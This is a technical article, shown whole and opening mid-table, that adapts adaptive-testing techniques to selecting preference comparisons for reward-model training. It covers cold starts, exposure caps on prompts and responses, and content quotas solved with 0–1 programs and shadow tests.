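| Random number, R | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Weight after 5 answers (s = 0.25) | 0.35 | **0.63** |
| Weight after 15 answers (s = 0.75) | **0.65** | 0.48 |

The less informative item B would win early in the test because of its higher random number, while item A would win later.

Olea and colleagues tested the progressive method as a remedy for capitalization on chance. At most ability levels, it reduced the share of items with overestimated discriminations by 5–10% without reducing accuracy. Matching items on difficulty alone almost eliminated the problem but made the ability estimates much less accurate.

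### Estimates that come from the same few labels

In adaptive testing, capitalization on chance starts with errors in a separate calibration study, and those errors stay in the item bank until someone recalibrates it. A reward model has no separate calibration, so the same labels determine both its weights and how informative the next comparisons seem.

If the language model is frozen, its features don't change, so label noise affects the score only through the predicted probabilities. If developers train the whole network, noise in the first labels also affects the features.

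Suppose annotators don't care about bullet points but happened to prefer the bulleted answer in most of the first 125 comparisons. The network may learn a strong bullet-point feature, and D-optimal selection will then favor pairs that differ in it. The labels on those pairs will correct the mistake, but they will take up part of a batch. The opposite mistake can last longer. If the first labels make a feature annotators care about seem irrelevant, the network may stop representing it, and annotators may never see the pairs that would correct the mistake.

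Adaptive selection causes similar gaps when test makers calibrate items during live tests. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* reports simulations with 180 items in which fully adaptive selection left 12–16% of items with too few answers when each item measured a single ability, while random selection left none. The PISA design prevents such gaps by giving every student two complete groups of questions in a fixed rotation, so that every item gets at least 250 answers in each country. An annotation campaign can prevent them by filling part of every batch with randomly chosen comparisons, even after the model has become fairly accurate.

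#### Near ties that aren't close

Rules that select near ties are especially unreliable at the start. Suppose the true reward differences in a pool and the errors in the model's estimates of them both have a standard deviation of 1. Pairs with an estimated difference of zero will truly differ by 0.56 on average, not much less than the 0.80 for pairs picked at random. If the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.5, the average for these apparent ties drops to 0.36.

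The greedy rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* is partly protected against this because its score also depends on the width of each comparison's interval. These widths are largest at the start, so they dominate the score until the estimates improve.

#### Priors and ensembles

Training without a prior can make the first scores useless. When there are fewer labels than features, some set of weights will almost always predict every label correctly. Doubling those weights fits the labels even better, so training pushes the predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks toward 0 for most comparisons.

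Even a single weight can show this. Suppose annotators prefer the warmer answer in the first three comparisons, each with a difference in warmth of 1. Without a prior, the best-fitting weight is infinite, and another such comparison seems to provide no information. With a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable weight is 0.88. The warmer answer then has a predicted 71% chance of winning, so the information from another such comparison, p(1 − p), is 0.21. In neural network training, a penalty on large weights has the same effect.

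Capitalization on chance also occurs with ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks, because the spread of a few networks' predictions is only a rough estimate of uncertainty. If all pairs in a pool are equally uncertain and the predictions of five networks are independent draws from a normal distribution, the 1% of pairs with the widest spread will appear at least 1.8 times as uncertain as they are. With 20 networks, the factor is still 1.4. A team can apply Willse's solution by choosing pairs with one half of the ensemble and measuring their uncertainty with the other half. Retraining also helps, provided the team recalculates the information from earlier batches with the new features.

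### Recent evidence on cold starts

The cold-start problem is the difficulty of selecting well with few or no labels. Research on it in preference learning is recent. In *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025) report finding no earlier work on it and cite benchmarks from other fields in which random selection outperforms well-known selection rules when the budget is small. Many rules favor outliers, which worsen the model and then its choices in the next round.

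A program can start with artificial labels before the annotator has compared any pairs. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cases differ most. The program samples pairs, labels each by the order of its two cases along that direction, and trains a first model on these labels. It then selects pairs for the annotator to compare. In tests with a simulated annotator who sometimes made mistakes, using data about credit, careers and socio-economic status, this consistently worked better than starting without labels.

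The trick probably suits those subjects better than chatbot answers. Indicators of wealth tend to rise together, so their main direction of variation is a plausible measure of wealth, but chatbot answers could easily differ mainly in length or topic. An existing reward model or an LLM judge would be a better source of artificial labels, but its biases would affect which pairs people see.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested a system for language models. The system starts with no labels. For each prompt, 30 open language models supply candidate responses. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicts each response's reward and how uncertain that prediction is. The system selects one pair per prompt, an LLM judge labels it, and the networks train again on all the labels so far.

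Double reversed Thompson sampling, one of the researchers' two new rules, uses the ensemble's uncertainty to draw a plausible reward for each response, then pairs the responses with the highest and lowest draws. At first, the predictions are so uncertain that the choice is nearly random. As labels accumulate, the rule increasingly picks pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. This shift from random to informed selection resembles the progressive method's, but its pace depends on the model's uncertainty instead of a fixed schedule.

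Melikidze and colleagues' system matched or outperformed datasets built with fixed rules while using as little as one-sixth of the labeled data. Their two new rules, which both select for large differences in quality, did better than the older heuristics and the established selection rules. This is good evidence that adaptive selection can work when it starts with no labeled data, at least with a frozen language model and an LLM judge. Human annotators might be harder to learn from because their opinions vary more.

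*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reported less encouraging results for a two-step rule in online DPO, where the policy being trained keeps supplying new responses. The rule first selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then filters the pairs by the difference in predicted reward. It had trouble improving on random pairs with the same budget. One likely reason is that a strong pretrained model already produces useful candidates. Selection has much more room to help when the pool comes from 30 models of very different quality.

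### How large the first random batch should be

A rough size for the first batch is 20 random labels per feature, which reduces the standard error of a predicted reward difference to about 0.5. If M contains the information from n comparisons and k is the number of features, the average of p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d over those comparisons is exactly k/n, because the sum is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is k. With p(1 − p) at around 0.2, the average squared standard error is about 5k/n, which equals 0.5² when n = 20k.

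A model with 50 features would need about 1,000 labels, or 1% of a campaign of 100,000. With 4,096 features, it would need about 82,000, which would leave few comparisons to select. In practice, a prior reduces this number, because k includes only the combinations of features that the labels measure better than the prior does. If the campaign's labels arrive in six equal weekly deliveries, the first contains about 16,700 labels, enough for around 830 such combinations.

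The team can choose the first batch without any labels, using G-optimal design or Han and colleagues' policy weighting, so label noise can't affect the choice. But a rule that favors large feature differences may fill the batch with odd cases, such as garbled answers or answers in the wrong language. A mostly random first batch is safer, and the team can hold out some of the batch's labels to check the model's predictions.

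After that, the progressive method is more useful for a campaign than stratification, because a team that can always generate more responses has little reason to save its best comparisons. But the progressive method's schedule was designed for tests of a few dozen questions. Six weekly deliveries on that schedule would be 100%, 83%, 67%, 50%, 33% and 17% random, which is wasteful if the first 1,000 labels have already made the predictions usable. A better schedule reduces the random share as the standard errors on held-out comparisons fall, and keeps a small random share until the end so that later labels can still reveal features the model has missed.

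## Limiting the overuse of a few prompts and responses

In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 people to take the new computerized version of the GRE, an admission test for US graduate schools, and memorize as many questions as they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), which gives the number of people as 20, reports that they collected 70–80% of the questions in a few weeks, though each took the test only once. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, suspended the computerized test for the last week of December and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also sued Kaplan over copyright. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan settled for $150,000. The judge nevertheless found that Kaplan had shown that some questions came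 up often enough to make cheating possible.

In practice, an adaptive test that always picks the most informative question keeps picking the same ones. This weakens ETS's earlier argument that adaptive tests are hard to memorize because different students get different questions. Selection rules for preference data can also overuse certain prompts and responses, though the harm is different.

### Why greedy selection reuses the same items

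Every test-taker starts with the same ability estimate, so a greedy rule gives everyone the same first question. After one answer there are only two possible estimates, and after two answers at most four. The first three questions therefore come from at most seven items, however large the bank is.

The estimates spread out later, but the computer still picks highly discriminating items over a wide range of abilities. In Han's example of four items, one has a discrimination of 0.5. The computer never picks that item because another is more informative at every ability from −3 to 3.

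The average exposure rate always equals the test length divided by the bank size, so a 20-item test drawn from a bank of 400 has an average rate of 5%. In Han's simulation of such a test, greedy selection left more than half the bank unused, so the other items must have had an average rate of over 10%.

van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, found an even more uneven pattern when they simulated a 50-question adaptive version of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Their bank contained 353 separate questions and reading passages. Without any control, 38 of these exceeded an exposure rate of 25%, and those 38 averaged 70%.

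A larger item bank lowers average exposure but doesn't stop a few items from being overused. *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools*, a report from ETS, found that a bank the size of six to eight conventional tests can support adaptive tests of half the length. Average exposure is then only 6–8%, but according to the report, such banks may not keep exposure low enough when testing is continuous.

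### Four ways to control exposure

#### Random choice among the best items

The computer can pick at random from the few most informative items instead of always taking the top one. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes two versions of this approach from the 1980s. In the 5-4-3-2-1 method, the computer draws the first item from the five most informative, the second from the top four, and so on. From the fifth item onward, it takes the most informative one. The randomesque method draws from a group of the same size throughout the test.

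Neither method guarantees a maximum exposure rate, because an item that isn't drawn for one question can usually be drawn for the next. If it stays among the best five for ten questions, the test-taker has an 89% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In Han's simulations, the randomesque method reduced the highest exposure rates only slightly. Georgiadou and colleagues cite simulations by Davis in which drawing from groups of six controlled exposure well, but drawing from groups of three did not.

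#### The Sympson–Hetter method

Sympson and Hetter's method from 1985 became the industry standard. It sets a cap on each item's exposure by distinguishing between selecting an item and administering it:

P(administered) = P(administered | selected) × P(selected).

Suppose the selection rule picks an item in 60% of tests and the cap is 20%. Each time the rule picks the item, the computer should show it to the test-taker with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Otherwise, the computer removes the item from this test and considers the next best one, which has its own probability of being shown.

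Finding these probabilities is harder than the example suggests, because restricting one item makes the rule select others more often. In the example, 40% of tests now need a replacement. If the same item is next best in all of them, and the rule already picked it in another 15% of tests, its selection rate rises to 55%. It then needs a probability of 0.2/0.55, or 0.36. Test makers find the probabilities by running repeated simulations, and have to start again if they change even one item in the bank.

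#### Making items ineligible before the test

Van der Linden and Veldkamp avoid these simulations. Before each test, their program decides at random which items are eligible, and it adjusts the odds according to what happened in earlier tests. As long as the eligible items can satisfy the test's other rules, an item's chance of being eligible is

cap × (tests in which it was eligible) / (tests in which it appeared),

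up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the cap is 25%, and an item was eligible in 500 of the first 1,000 tests and appeared in 400 of those. Its chance of being eligible for the next test is 0.25 × 500/400, or 31%. Since it appears in 80% of the tests for which it is eligible, its exposure rate from then on should be about 25%.

In the simulated LSAT, this kept every item's exposure rate below the cap, apart from random deviations of less than one percentage point, and the rates were stable after 1,000 test-takers. Test makers can also add or remove items while the test is in use. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi, 2020) later made the method respond faster at the start.

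#### Adding noise to the items' discriminations

Methods that count exposures need a shared record, which is inconvenient when many servers run tests at once. BanditCAT, the selection method that Sharpnack and colleagues built for the Duolingo practice test, limits exposure through randomness alone. For each question, it draws one or more values for the test-taker's ability from its current distribution. It also draws a discrimination for every item from a distribution centered on the item's estimate, then picks the item that would be most informative if these draws were correct. To set the amount of randomness, the researchers simulated new tests using the answers of earlier test-takers with similar ability.

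In one section, test-takers decide whether a word is real. The most common item accounted for 0.56–0.74% of all the words shown, depending on the version of the test. Each test has 18 of these questions and never repeats an item, so a share of 0.74% means that the item appeared in about 13% of tests.

### What exposure control costs

In the LSAT simulation, the cap had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the ability estimates. It affected only 38 questions and passages, and the bank had good substitutes for them. In Han's simulations, the randomesque method also had little effect on standard errors.

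Exposure caps make measurement less precise when there are few suitable substitutes for the capped items. A 20% cap on an item's overall exposure still allows every test-taker in the top fifth to see it, so some test makers also cap exposure within each ability group. When Han simulated this with six groups, the standard errors rose sharply for abilities below −1.5 and above 1.5. The bank had few very easy or very hard items, so under the cap the computer had to use unsuitable ones instead.

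Capping the use of popular items can still leave many others unused. In Leroux and Dodd's (2016) simulations with two item banks, the Sympson–Hetter method left 27–28% of one bank and 45–50% of the other unused, while the randomesque method left 14% and 27–29%. A method that combines a cap with the gradual shift from random to informed selection used every item.

The Duolingo experiments don't show how much the noise alone reduced the test's reliability, because the comparison test was also four times as long. When people took the 72-word comparison test twice, their scores had a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.54–0.59 for BanditCAT's 18 words. The standard formula for shortening a test would predict only 0.38 at 18 words, so adaptive selection seems to have raised the correlation by more than the noise lowered it.

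### The problems that remain without theft

Annotators have little reason to steal comparisons, since they don't get a score and there is usually no answer key. (Check pairs are an exception, because a careless annotator who recognizes them can answer only those carefully.) Han says test makers don't need exposure control for medical questionnaires or personality measures, and the same would be true of preference data if theft were the only concern.

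When each comparison gets one label, comparisons rarely repeat, but prompts and responses do. If a prompt has ten responses, each response is in nine pairs, so a selection rule can fill a large part of a batch with that prompt without repeating a comparison.

#### One response in many comparisons

Shen and colleagues illustrated their selection rules with a simple reward function of two variables. D-optimal selection often compared many points with a single anchor point. Choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference also matched a few extreme points with many others.

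Reusing an anchor response in many comparisons causes problems when annotators or the model misjudge it. Suppose a campaign compares one response with 50 others, and that response contains an invented statistic that impresses most annotators. The resulting bias affects all 50 comparisons. Collecting more labels reduces random noise but not this shared error, and the reward model may attribute the wins to another feature of the response, such as its length.

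Anchors can be inefficient even without such errors. Suppose ten responses have separate strengths and nearly equal rewards, and annotators can make 45 comparisons. They could compare each pair once, or compare one response, the anchor, with each of the other nine five times. Using the anchor doubles the variance of the estimated difference between any two of those nine, because the estimate combines the errors from both responses' comparisons with the anchor. D-optimal selection would choose the 45 different pairs. It favors anchors when responses share features and one response has extreme values of them, since that response differs a lot from all the others.

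Shen and colleagues' experiments on language models don't show how much a few prompts and responses would be overused in a real campaign, because each round used a random 1.25% of the prompts, which already limited how often each prompt could appear.

#### Many labels on the same prompt

Labels on the same prompt often share an error. Suppose a team wants to know how much people value warmth in general, and 50 of its labels are for a prompt from someone whose dog has just died. Annotators will probably value warmth more for that prompt than for others, so all 50 labels bias the estimate upward.

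Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n labels are spread evenly over prompts with m labels each, and the errors of two labels on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the labels are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula is exact for a simple average and only approximate for a reward model's weights. With 500 labels on 10 prompts and a correlation of just 0.05, it gives 500/(1 + 49 × 0.05), or 145.

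| Prompts | Labels per prompt | Worth in independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 250 | 2 | 476 |
| 100 | 5 | 417 |
| 50 | 10 | 345 |
| 10 | 50 | 145 |

Buying more labels on the same 10 prompts would hardly help, because together the labels on those prompts can never be worth more than 10/0.05, or 200, independent labels. Fisher information doesn't account for this because it assumes that labels are independent given the weights, so a selection rule that uses it will overestimate the value of returning to the same prompt.

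One label per prompt isn't always best either, because annotators need time to read a new prompt. If this costs c times as much as one more comparison on a prompt they have already read, the most economical number of labels per prompt is

m = √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ].

For a short question, c might be 0.2, which gives about two labels per prompt when ρ is 0.05. With the same ρ, a long document with c = 2 gets about six. Buying only one label on each long document would cost 80% more per independent label than buying six.

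Collecting several labels on a prompt can have other benefits. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated annotating test sets for reward models with a fixed number of comparisons. Using more responses per prompt made the test set better at predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of several responses, but when the number of comparisons was small, this benefit soon faded as the number of responses grew. When the reward model was used for PPO training instead, more responses per prompt made no significant difference.

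Annotators may also get tired of a prompt, or start repeating their earlier verdicts without rereading the responses. The risk depends on how many comparisons on the same prompt each person gets. If 25 annotators share fifty comparisons on one prompt equally, each gets only two.

#### Near-copies in the same batch

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) found that batches of the top-scoring items contain many near-copies and are sometimes worse than random batches. The method it introduces avoids this but is slow.

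*Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a fix that needs much less computation and resembles random choice among the best items. It draws examples at random, with probabilities proportional to the score raised to a power β. Setting β to zero gives random selection, while a very high β amounts to taking the top scorers. If one example has twice the score of another, it is twice as likely to be drawn next when β = 1 and 16 times as likely when β = 4. Georgiadou and colleagues describe INFO4, an older method for tests that also used the fourth power.

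The randomness helps because scores go out of date as labels arrive. In the 2021 experiments, the ranking of examples by score changed more with every label, especially among the highest scorers. On a set of handwritten digits with four repetitions of each image, random draws did better than taking the top scorers and almost as well as BatchBALD. Choosing 100 examples from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds, compared with about an hour and a half for BatchBALD. These were image tasks, but the method doesn't depend on images, so it would be easy to try on comparisons.

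#### Comparisons that stay uncertain

Some examples look informative because the model can't learn them. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied this in visual question answering. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of selection rules failed to beat random selection.

The cause was collective outliers, the researchers' term for large groups of examples that the models of the time couldn't learn. Some questions required reading text in the image or knowing what a car's emblem stood for. Others were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. These examples made up 25–30% of the data, and the selection rules picked many of them early. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, the rules became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less.

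A campaign can't copy this remedy directly, because the researchers identified the outliers by training on the whole pool with its correct answers. Some of the damage also depended on the model, since a newer one might easily read the text in an image. For preference data, the lasting outliers are more likely to be pairs on which people disagree for no predictable reason, such as two equally good poems, or pairs whose comparison depends on facts annotators can't check.

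Entropy sampling can keep selecting such pairs indefinitely, because their predicted split stays near 50:50. Past-aware D-optimal selection should shift to other pairs, since it counts earlier labels as information even if the model learned nothing from them. For example, a near tie whose reward difference has a variance of 4 starts with a score of 1. After 20 labels on comparisons with the same feature differences, its score falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the features stay roughly the same when the network is retrained.

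Selection can work despite noisy answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people with two kinds of noise. A Bayesian selection method still beat random questions when the simulated people made random errors in their answers, but it usually did no better than random when the noise affected the preferences themselves.

### A procedure for setting caps

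1. Select a batch without any caps and count how often each prompt and response appears. If the labels are already well spread, stop here. In Han's simulations, adding the Sympson–Hetter method to stratification by discrimination changed nothing, because no item had exceeded 20% in the first place.
2. Group near-duplicates before setting any limits. A thousand requests for a cover letter that differ only in the job title should count as one prompt, or as a few. Van der Linden and Veldkamp give similar advice for reading passages: cap the passage, and the questions attached to it can't exceed the cap. Also drop pairs whose two responses are nearly identical.
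3. Set the prompt cap from the reading cost and the correlation. Measuring the correlation takes a lot of data. Two labels on each of 2,500 random prompts would give a standard error of about 0.02. Without such data, a cap of five is a reasonable start for short prompts, as it wastes at most 17% of the labels if the correlation is 0.05 and at most 29% if it is 0.1.
4. Set a separate cap on responses, because a prompt cap of six still allows one response to appear in all six comparisons. A response cap of three prevents this and needs at least four responses per prompt, which form exactly six pairs. Exempt any response that the team deliberately reuses to link different prompts.
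5. Limit how many comparisons on the same prompt each annotator gets, and don't show them all in a row unless the prompt is long enough for the saved reading time to matter.
6. Build the batch greedily. After each choice, update the information matrix and the counts, and remove every comparison that would break a cap. One program sees the whole batch, so it can apply the caps exactly and doesn't need the Sympson–Hetter probabilities. Random noise like BanditCAT's is more useful when many servers choose pairs for users in real time.
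7. Calculate what the caps cost. For D-optimal selection with k weights, divide the determinant of the capped batch by that of the uncapped one and take the kth root. A result of 0.95 means that the caps cost as much information as losing 5% of the labels. That is a bargain if they also reduce the number of labels per prompt from 50 to 5, which nearly triples the labels' worth when the correlation is 0.05.
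8. After each batch, look for groups of comparisons that have received many labels without any improvement in predictions on new comparisons of the same kind. Stop selecting from these groups and have someone read a sample. The team may need expert annotators or clearer instructions, or the pairs may simply be ties.

### When a cap only wastes labels

When the cap on labels per prompt is too close to the average, the selection rule has almost no choice left, and the team needs more prompts rather than a stricter cap. Suppose a team must deliver 16,700 labels a week from 5,000 prompts, an average of 3.3 per prompt. A cap of three would yield too few labels, and a cap of four would force the team to use at least 4,175 of the prompts, including many that the selection rule would have skipped.

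Caps are also a mistake when each user is a separate examinee, as in personalized reward models. The most informative comparisons should go to many users, because calibration depends on users answering the same comparisons. Each user's weights depend only on that user's answers and the shared calibration, so reusing a comparison for 1,000 users doesn't add 1,000 related errors to anyone's estimate. But an error in the calibration affects everyone, so the most used comparisons should be recalibrated first.

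It may also make sense to exempt rare prompts from the cap. If the pool has only 20 prompts about drug interactions, and errors on that topic are dangerous, a cap of five labels per prompt limits the whole topic to 100 labels. More prompts would be better, but until the team has them, extra labels on the same prompts are worth buying even though they are correlated.

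## Balancing content across topics, response types and annotators

Caps on prompts and responses prevent repetition within a batch, but the batch can still consist almost entirely of coding questions. Test makers control the mixture with content constraints, which set the minimum and maximum number of items from each category.

Stocking and Swanson (1993), in *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing*, simulated a 27-item verbal test that called for exactly six analogies, five sentence completions and eight antonyms. When the computer ignored those numbers and chose the most informative items, the tests averaged 0.9 analogies, 9.5 sentence completions and 8.7 antonyms. Their reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people) was 0.94, compared with 0.91 when the computer tried to follow all the rules. By the standard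 formula for test length, following the rules lowered reliability about as much as dropping a third of the items would.

Test makers accept this loss of precision because a precise score is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. The mix of items matters because people are better at some topics than others. Suppose a student's ability is 1 in algebra and −1 in geometry. A test with equal numbers of well-matched items from each will give an estimate of 0. If four-fifths of the items are algebra, the estimate will be about 0.66, and if four-fifths are geometry, about −0.66, so two students with identical skills could get very different scores if their tests had different mixes.

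Unlike a fixed test, an adaptive test can give different people different mixtures of items, because some kinds of item tend to be easier than others. In Stocking and Swanson's simulation, many people of below-average ability got three analogies on aesthetic or philosophical topics, and many of above-average ability got three or four antonyms about human relations, although the program was designed to keep to a limit of two in both cases. Content constraints are therefore part of a test's validity, meaning whether it measures what its makers intend.

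Reward models have a similar weakness when their features don't capture how preferences change with the topic. Suppose an extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the reward of a coding answer and subtracts 0.4 from the reward of an answer to someone in distress. If the model has only one weight for length, and 80% of the labels are about coding and the rest about distress, it will estimate that weight at around 0.24. More labels in the same proportions will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be wrong for answers to people in distress. If the model has a separate weight for each topic, the mix of topics affects only how precisely it estimates each weight.

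To compare the methods, suppose a team must choose three of six comparisons. Three are about coding, with information values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, one is medical, with a value of 0.5, and two are about safety, with values of 0.4 and 0.3. For simplicity, we assume these values can be added. The three coding comparisons would give a total of 2.4. If the team wants at least one safety comparison and at most two about coding, the best choice is the coding comparisons worth 0.9 and 0.8 and the safety comparison worth 0.4. Their total is 2.1, which is 12.5% less information than without the rules.

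### Filling the emptiest category

The simplest method is a script that fixes the category of each question in advance. Kingsbury and Zara's 1989 method is more flexible. Before each question, the computer finds the category furthest below its target share and picks the most informative item in it. Suppose the targets are 50% coding, 20% medical and 30% safety, and the first ten comparisons include six, two and two. Safety is ten percentage points short, so the next comparison is about safety. Because the method uses percentages, it also works when test length varies.

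However, it needs exact targets, which can waste information. In the example, targets of two-thirds coding and one-third safety lead to the best choice. A target of one-third for each topic also satisfies both rules, but it leads to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which total only 1.8.

Han points out that the categories also come in the same order for every test-taker. A modified version can choose the next item from any category that hasn't reached its maximum, which makes the order less predictable and gives it more items to choose from. Annotators gain nothing by guessing the next topic, so an annotation campaign would benefit only from the wider choice.

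Overlapping categories are a bigger problem. Ten topics, eight languages, four risk levels and three length classes make 960 combinations. A weekly batch of 16,700 comparisons would average 17 per combination, and the pool would probably have nothing for some of them. Han suggests applying the method once for each kind of category, but the results can conflict, for example when the topic furthest behind has no prompts in the language furthest behind.

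### Trading rules against information

Stocking and Swanson's weighted deviations method can handle overlapping categories because it treats the rules as goals. Each rule has a lower bound, an upper bound and a weight. For every unused item, the computer calculates how far outside each bound the test would be with that item added, multiplies each deviation by its rule's weight and adds up the results. It then picks the item with the lowest total. Information counts as another goal, with a target set too high to reach so that more information always helps.

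Suppose information has a weight of 1 in the example and both content rules have a weight of 0.2. The computer first picks the coding comparisons with 0.9 and 0.8. For the third place, the remaining coding comparison scores 0.5 (0.7 minus a penalty of 0.2), the medical one scores 0.5, and the better safety one scores 0.6 because it removes a penalty, so the computer picks the safety comparison. If the content rules had weights of 0.05, it would pick the third coding comparison and break both rules.

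Finding good weights takes trial and error. Stocking and Swanson ran repeated simulations to set the weights for a verbal test with 41 content rules. In the final version, about 65% of test takers still received the wrong number of antonym questions about human relations.

The maximum priority index multiplies information by the urgency of each rule. Born and Frey (2017), in *Heuristic Constraint Management Methods in Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, give the formula as

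priority = I × Π (w·f), with f = (b − x)/b,

where the product covers the rules that apply to the item. In each rule, w is the weight, b is the number of items required and x is the number already chosen. If a test needs ten multiple-choice items and has five, f is 0.5, which halves the priority of every other multiple-choice item. When rules are ranges, the computer can first meet the minimums and then use the maximums as b.

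In the example, this version selects the better safety comparison first and then the best coding one. The next coding comparison has a priority of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the medical comparison, with a priority of 0.5, is chosen next. The final set satisfies both rules but has a total of 1.8, because the index lowers the priority of coding comparisons before coding reaches its limit.

Cheng and Chang (2009), in *The maximum priority index method for severely constrained item selection*, reported that the priority index produced fewer constraint violations than the weighted deviations method, with equal precision. He, Diao and Hauser (2014), in *A Comparison of Four Item-Selection Methods for Severely Constrained CATs*, found less difference between the two. A third method, the weighted penalty model, satisfied the constraints considerably better than either. It rescales the total content penalty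 to between 0 and 1 before combining it with information, so the test maker can set the trade-off directly. Born and Frey, who studied tests of several abilities, recommend the priority index for up to a moderate number of constraints and the weighted penalty model for many.

### Shadow tests

In the comparison by He and colleagues, the shadow test did best on accuracy and compliance with the rules. Van der Linden and Reese (1998) proposed the method in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*. Before each item, the computer assembles a complete test that satisfies every rule, includes all the items already given and is as informative as possible at the current ability estimate. It gives the test-taker the most informative unused item from this shadow test, returns the other unused items to the bank and assembles a new shadow test after the answer.

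Assembling a shadow test is a 0–1 program, an optimization problem in which every variable is either 0 or 1. Let xᵢ be 1 if item i is in the test and 0 if it isn't, and let Iᵢ be its information. The program is to maximize Σ Iᵢxᵢ, subject to these rules:

- The sum of all the xᵢ equals the test length, n.
- For each category, the sum of the xᵢ in it lies between a lower and an upper bound.
- xᵢ = 1 for every item already given.

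With the six comparisons numbered in the order above, the first program is

maximize 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 0.4x₅ + 0.3x₆

subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ = 3, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2 and x₅ + x₆ ≥ 1.

The solution is x₁ = x₂ = x₅ = 1, so the annotator sees comparison 1 first. Suppose the label then lowers the information in the other two coding comparisons to 0.45 and 0.35. The best shadow test that includes comparison 1 now also includes the medical comparison and the more informative safety comparison, so the annotator sees the medical comparison next.

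Planning the whole test also prevents early choices from making later requirements impossible to meet. Suppose a set of three must include a safety comparison and a Spanish one, and the only Spanish comparison is the medical one. A method that takes the most informative comparison until a rule stops it will start with two about coding, which leaves one place for the two required comparisons. The shadow test leaves room for both, so it never selects the second coding comparison.

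Van der Linden and Veldkamp note that real tests can have hundreds of rules, and that a computer in 2002 could already assemble a shadow test in less than a second. A test-taker's answers change the information values but not the rules, so if the program can find a solution for one test-taker, it can find one for everyone. If it can't find any, the item bank lacks something the rules require. The main practical obstacle is expertise. Born and Frey point out that users need optimization software and considerable knowledge of linear programming, while the other methods are much easier to set up.

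### Applying quotas to a batch

How much content balancing a campaign needs depends on whether it fits a reward model for each user or one shared by all annotators. With personalized reward models, each user's short set of questions should cover the important topics. Shadow tests suit this case well because the program chooses the next question after every answer. If all annotators share one reward function, only the collection as a whole has to be balanced. A team that orders a week's labels at once can solve the 0–1 program once, without shadow tests.

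If the categories don't overlap, choosing comparisons doesn't require optimization software. A program can fill each category's minimum with the best comparisons in that category, then fill the remaining places with the best remaining comparisons from any category that hasn't reached its maximum.

The program also assumes that information is additive across comparisons, which is not true of D-optimal selection. One solution is to use the fixed scores from Shen and colleagues' shortcut as the Iᵢ. The team can then exclude near-copies with overlap groups, which are lists from which a test may use only one item. Stocking and Swanson's bank of 518 items had 528 such groups. Another solution is to build the batch greedily, as with caps, and skip any comparison that would make a minimum impossible to reach.

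Solving the program again without a rule shows how much that rule lowers the total. In the original example, dropping only the limit on coding leaves the total at 2.1, because the safety minimum already takes up the third place. Dropping only the safety minimum raises the total to 2.2, and dropping both rules raises it to 2.4. Testing the rules one at a time would therefore account for only 0.1 of the 0.3 by which they lower the total together.

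Quotas also depend on categorizing prompts correctly. Suppose 1% of prompts come from people in a crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of all other prompts. Only 31% of the flagged prompts would be real cases, so a quota of 1,000 crisis comparisons would contain about 310 real ones. For rare categories, people should check the prompts before annotators compare the responses.

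### Choosing a blueprint

Test makers usually start from an agreed blueprint, which sets out what each part of the test must contain. *Effects of Item Bank Design and Item Selection on Content Balance* (2015) describes one for Smarter Balanced, a US school testing consortium whose content specifications are based on the Common Core school standards.

Preference data have no such standards, and developers disclose little about their choices. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, the Gemini 1.5 report describes prompt selection only as "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases." Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, the preferences of particular groups or individuals, or some robust combination.

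A team can match the blueprint to expected use, emphasize rare but serious harms, or treat all topics equally. The second option has a simple formula if each topic has its own weights and its squared error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the topic's number of labels. Let s be the topic's share of use and h the harm from an error of a given size. Expected harm is then proportional to the sum of s·h/n over all topics. For a fixed budget, this sum is lowest when n is proportional to √(s·h).

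In the following table, errors on medical topics do 4 times as much harm as errors on everyday topics or coding, and errors in a crisis do 25 times as much.

| Topic | Share of use | Labels if all errors are equally harmful | Labels if harm differs | Equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 45% | 32% | 25% |
| Coding | 30% | 32% | 23% | 25% |
| Medical | 9% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
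| Crisis | 1% | 6% | 21% | 25% |

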